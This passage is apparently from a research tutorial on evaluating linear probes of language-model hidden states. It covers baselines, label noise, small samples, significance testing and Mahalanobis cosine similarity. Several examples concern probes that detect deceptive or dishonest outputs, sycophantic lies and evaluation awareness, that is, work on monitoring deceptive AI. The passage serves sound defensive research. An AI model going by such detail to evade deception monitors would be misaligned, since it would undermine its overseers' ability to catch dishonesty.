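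Each validation sample had only 25 honest and 25 deceptive examples. For a probe with a true AUROC of 0.75, the standard error on a sample of that size is about 0.07, more than twice the gain of 0.032. The wording of the instructions explained 71% of the variance in performance across 2,000 probes, while the layer explained less than 3%. The search should therefore vary the kind of source data as well as the formula for the direction.

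### Compare a range of corrections

The mass-mean direction is one end of the family $w_\lambda$ and, with balanced classes, the limit of logistic regression as the penalty grows. Plotting held-out accuracy against $\lambda$ or the penalty is therefore more informative than comparing only two probes. A reasonable grid for $\lambda$ runs from $0.01\tau$ to $100\tau$ in tenfold steps, with the mass-mean direction as the last point. The penalties for logistic regression should cover a similarly wide range.

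If accuracy rises all the way to the mass-mean end, the source covariance is probably misleading on new data. A peak in the middle suggests a partial correction, and a flat curve means the choice hardly matters on these datasets. For preference pairs, the covariance should be computed from the differences within pairs, so that the probe doesn't correct for variation between prompts.

Accuracy on familiar data can't replace this comparison. With enough data, the fully corrected direction has the highest signal-to-noise ratio on the source distribution by construction, whatever the target distribution is. *How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026) shows the usual order on familiar data. Its probes predict which of two conflicting instructions Llama-3.1-8B follows. At each method's best layer, balanced accuracy was 0.81 for mass-mean, 0.92 for logistic regression and 0.97 for the covariance-corrected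 direction. A developer choosing by these scores would pick the corrected direction, which did worst of the three in Mallen and colleagues' hardest transfer test.

Performance on familiar data may not show which penalty to choose. *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* (2026) tested logistic-regression probes that predict whether a model needs a tool, and found stable AUROC for penalties from 10 to 10,000. Probes can also score near the maximum on familiar data and still fail elsewhere. Ying and colleagues' probes scored above 0.95 on the kind of truth they were trained on but almost completely failed on sycophantic lies. Testing on familiar data is still a useful check for bugs and estimation errors, since a probe that fails there is unlikely to work on new data.

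### Baselines that a probe should beat

*Opening LLM Judges* (Mukherjee and Sitaram, 2026) shows why a high accuracy needs context. The paper studied 50 language models as judges on an adversarial part of LLMBar, where the worse answer looks better on the surface. The table gives average agreement with the human labels.

| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Model's own verdict, averaged over both answer orders | 0.456 |
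| Probe trained on shuffled labels, surface features removed | 0.507 |
| Probe with surface features removed | 0.686 |
| Always prefer the shorter answer | 0.799 |
| Probe on hidden states | 0.846 |

The probe beats the model's verdict by 39 points but beats the length rule by less than 5. To test whether the probe had only learned length, Mukherjee and Sitaram regressed out nine surface features, including length and position. The probe still scored 0.686, well above the result for shuffled labels, so the hidden states carry other information about quality. But they trained and tested each probe on the same benchmark, so the results don't show that this information transfers.

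Across eight benchmarks, the probe's gain over the verdict was largest where length best predicted the label, with a rank correlation of 0.90. Mukherjee and Sitaram recommend treating a strong link between length and label as a sign that a probe is worth training. But a probe trained on such a benchmark may learn length and fail when the preference for short or long answers reverses. The length baseline should therefore use the source data to learn whether short or long answers are preferred, and keep that preference on the target data. If the probe and the baseline fail on the same shift, the developer can try the remedies for spurious cues, such as balancing length.

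Random directions provide a baseline for the trained probe. *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) draws them from a Gaussian distribution that matches the trained probe's statistics and applies them at the same layer. On preference pairs, random directions average 50% accuracy, but a single one can do much better or worse if its scores correlate with response length. A few hundred draws give a range of accuracies to compare with the trained probe's. Fitting a probe to shuffled labels also tests the fitting procedure, and that probe should score near chance too.

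Zero-shot judgment needs no labels. To compare two answers, one asks the model which is better, asks again with the order swapped, and averages the probabilities, as Maiya and colleagues do to reduce position bias. Zero-shot judgment is sometimes a strong baseline. In the medical study *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts*, the model's own probability of "Yes" came within 0.01 AUROC of the logistic-regression probe on the two larger models. It also lost less than the probe when the writing style changed (0.063 against 0.095).

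Noisy labels limit the accuracy of every method. *Low-Resource Preference Adaptation of LLMs via Activation-Based Label Propagation* (2026) found that linear probes reach about 58–62% on HH-RLHF and 75–80% on Nectar, another preference dataset. It suggests that the HH-RLHF probes are near the limit because annotators agree with each other only about 63% of the time. But agreement between annotators isn't a strict ceiling. If each annotator independently matches a shared underlying preference 75.5% of the time, two annotators agree on

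$$0.755^2 + 0.245^2 \approx 0.63$$

of the pairs, while a perfect predictor of the shared preference would match 75.5% of the labels. Mukherjee and Sitaram's probes indeed reached 0.756 on MT-Bench, where human agreement was 0.646.

### When labels are few

With very few labels, it helps that mass-mean has no penalty to tune, because tuning would use up some of the labels. Noise in the class means is still a problem. With $n$ examples per class and a variance of 1 in each of $d$ dimensions, its signal-to-noise ratio on new data is about

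$$\frac{\lVert\delta\rVert^2}{\sqrt{\lVert\delta\rVert^2 + 2d/n}}$$

With 25 examples per class and a true mean difference of length 3, this gives an AUROC of 0.64 in 4,096 dimensions and 0.90 in 200. Real hidden states often vary mainly along a few directions, so a small sample can work better than the number of dimensions suggests.

Tyagi and Heimersheim (2026), in *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, tested probes for spam and dishonesty with 1 to 150 positive examples. They fixed the penalty in advance because a developer with so few examples couldn't spare any for tuning. With 1 to 10 positive examples, using hundreds or thousands of negative examples instead of an equal number raised the AUROC of the five best probes by about 0.05 on average. With 50 or more positive examples, the gain almost disappeared.

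The benefit of extra negative examples didn't clearly carry over to new data. When Tyagi and Heimersheim tested the email spam probes on text messages, the extra negative examples raised AUROC by 0.012 with 1 to 10 positive examples and lowered it by 0.011 with 50 to 150.

They compared logistic regression with a probe that scores a hidden state by its cosine similarity to the positive mean minus its cosine similarity to the negative mean. This cosine probe resembles mass-mean but rescales both class means and every hidden state to length 1. The cosine probe's performance fell markedly when they added many synthetic positive examples, possibly because repetitive examples shifted the positive mean. The same could happen to a mass-mean direction, but they left plain mass-mean and LDA to future work.

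The best method can change as the training set grows. *Probing Physics in Motion Diffusion Models Against Their Own Estimate* (2026) compared a score based on one feature with a linear probe on 512 features, in models that generate human motion. The single feature did better in a pilot with 64 prompts, 12 of them held out for testing, but in the full experiment the probe overtook it between 52 and 100 training prompts. Motion models are only an analogy for language models, but the result is a reason to repeat the comparison with, say, 25, 50, 100, 200 and 400 labels, using several random subsets of each size.

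The tool-use study provides such a curve for logistic regression on familiar data. Across six models, AUROC was 0.81 to 0.89 with 90 labels and 0.89 to 0.96 with 900, so the first 90 labels provided much of the signal. Under distribution shift, labels from another dataset may help more than additional labels from the same one.

### Is a four-point lead real?

Suppose two probes rank the same 300 target pairs. The first is right and the second wrong on 30 pairs, and the reverse happens on 18. The first probe leads by $12/300$, or 4 percentage points. McNemar's test uses only the 48 pairs on which exactly one probe is right:

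$$\chi^2 = \frac{(30-18)^2}{30+18} = 3.0, \qquad p \approx 0.08$$

If the probes were equally good, a gap at least this large would occur about 8% of the time, or about 11% by an exact binomial test. The 95% confidence interval for the lead runs from about −0.5 to 8.5 points. One would need about 780 pairs to have an 80% chance of detecting a true lead of 4 points at the 5% significance level, assuming the probes disagree at the same rate.

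A developer can compare the probes by labeling only the pairs on which they disagree, because the other 252 pairs don't affect the test. Measuring either probe's overall accuracy still requires labels for a random sample of all pairs.

The test treats the pairs as independent. If several pairs come from the same prompt, one should resample whole prompts instead. The medical study does this by keeping the correct and incorrect answers to each question together in every resample.

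#### Resample over shifts

A significant lead on one shift says little about the next one, as the wide spread of results in GENIES shows. Results should therefore appear separately for each shift, and the confidence interval for the average should come from resampling whole shifts. If the true lead varies between shifts with variance $\sigma_b^2$, and $v$ is the sampling variance contributed by a single pair, the average over $K$ shifts with $n$ pairs each has variance

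$$\frac{\sigma_b^2}{K} + \frac{v}{Kn}$$

Adding pairs to each shift reduces only the second term. Suppose the true lead has a standard deviation of 5 points between shifts and the probes disagree as often as in the example above. With 6,000 labeled pairs, the standard error is 2.3 points if the pairs are split into five shifts of 1,200 and 1.2 points if they are split into 20 shifts of 300.

The same reasoning applies to conclusions about several language models. Mukherjee and Sitaram's 50 judges came from 21 model families. The 95% interval for the probe's average gain over the raw verdict was 0.105 to 0.129 when resampling individual judges, but widened to 0.089 to 0.127 when resampling whole families.

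### Explaining transfer with Mahalanobis cosine similarity

The covariance-weighted cosine from the earlier sections is called Mahalanobis cosine similarity (MCS). For a source probe $w$ and a reference probe $w_{\mathrm{ref}}$ trained on the target data, it is

$$\mathrm{MCS}(w, w_{\mathrm{ref}}) = \frac{w^{\top}\Sigma_{\mathrm{tot}}\,w_{\mathrm{ref}}}{\sqrt{w^{\top}\Sigma_{\mathrm{tot}}\,w}\,\sqrt{w_{\mathrm{ref}}^{\top}\Sigma_{\mathrm{tot}}\,w_{\mathrm{ref}}}}$$

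Here $\Sigma_{\mathrm{tot}}$ is the covariance of all the target states together.

Ying and colleagues found that MCS has a nearly linear relationship with target AUROC, with an $R^2$ of 0.98 on truthfulness datasets and at least 0.93 in every other setting they tested. They explain this for balanced classes with normally distributed scores. If the reference is the target's LDA direction, the numerator is proportional to $w \cdot \delta_T$, the gap between the source probe's average scores for good and bad target answers. When the reference separates the classes very well, the relationship becomes

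$$\text{AUROC} \approx \Phi\!\left(\frac{\sqrt2\,\mathrm{MCS}}{\sqrt{1-\mathrm{MCS}^2}}\right)$$

AUROC then rises almost linearly with MCS, from 0.61 at an MCS of 0.2 to 0.73 at 0.4, 0.86 at 0.6 and 0.97 at 0.8.

The reference probe should be a logistic regression or LDA. With a mass-mean reference, $R^2$ fell to 0.79. Mass-mean scores can contain a lot of nuisance variation, so a source probe can correlate with them without separating good answers from bad. Using the within-class covariance instead of $\Sigma_{\mathrm{tot}}$ also lowered $R^2$, to 0.83.

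A developer who has the labeled target data that the reference probe needs could use it to measure the source probe's AUROC directly. But the MCS between two source probes, which is the correlation between their scores, requires only unlabeled target answers. If the correlation is low, the choice between the probes could matter a great deal. Even if it is 0.99 and one probe has an AUROC of 0.79, the formula allows the other probe's AUROC to be anywhere from 0.71 to 0.86. Labeling the pairs on which the two probes disagree is a more reliable way to choose between them.
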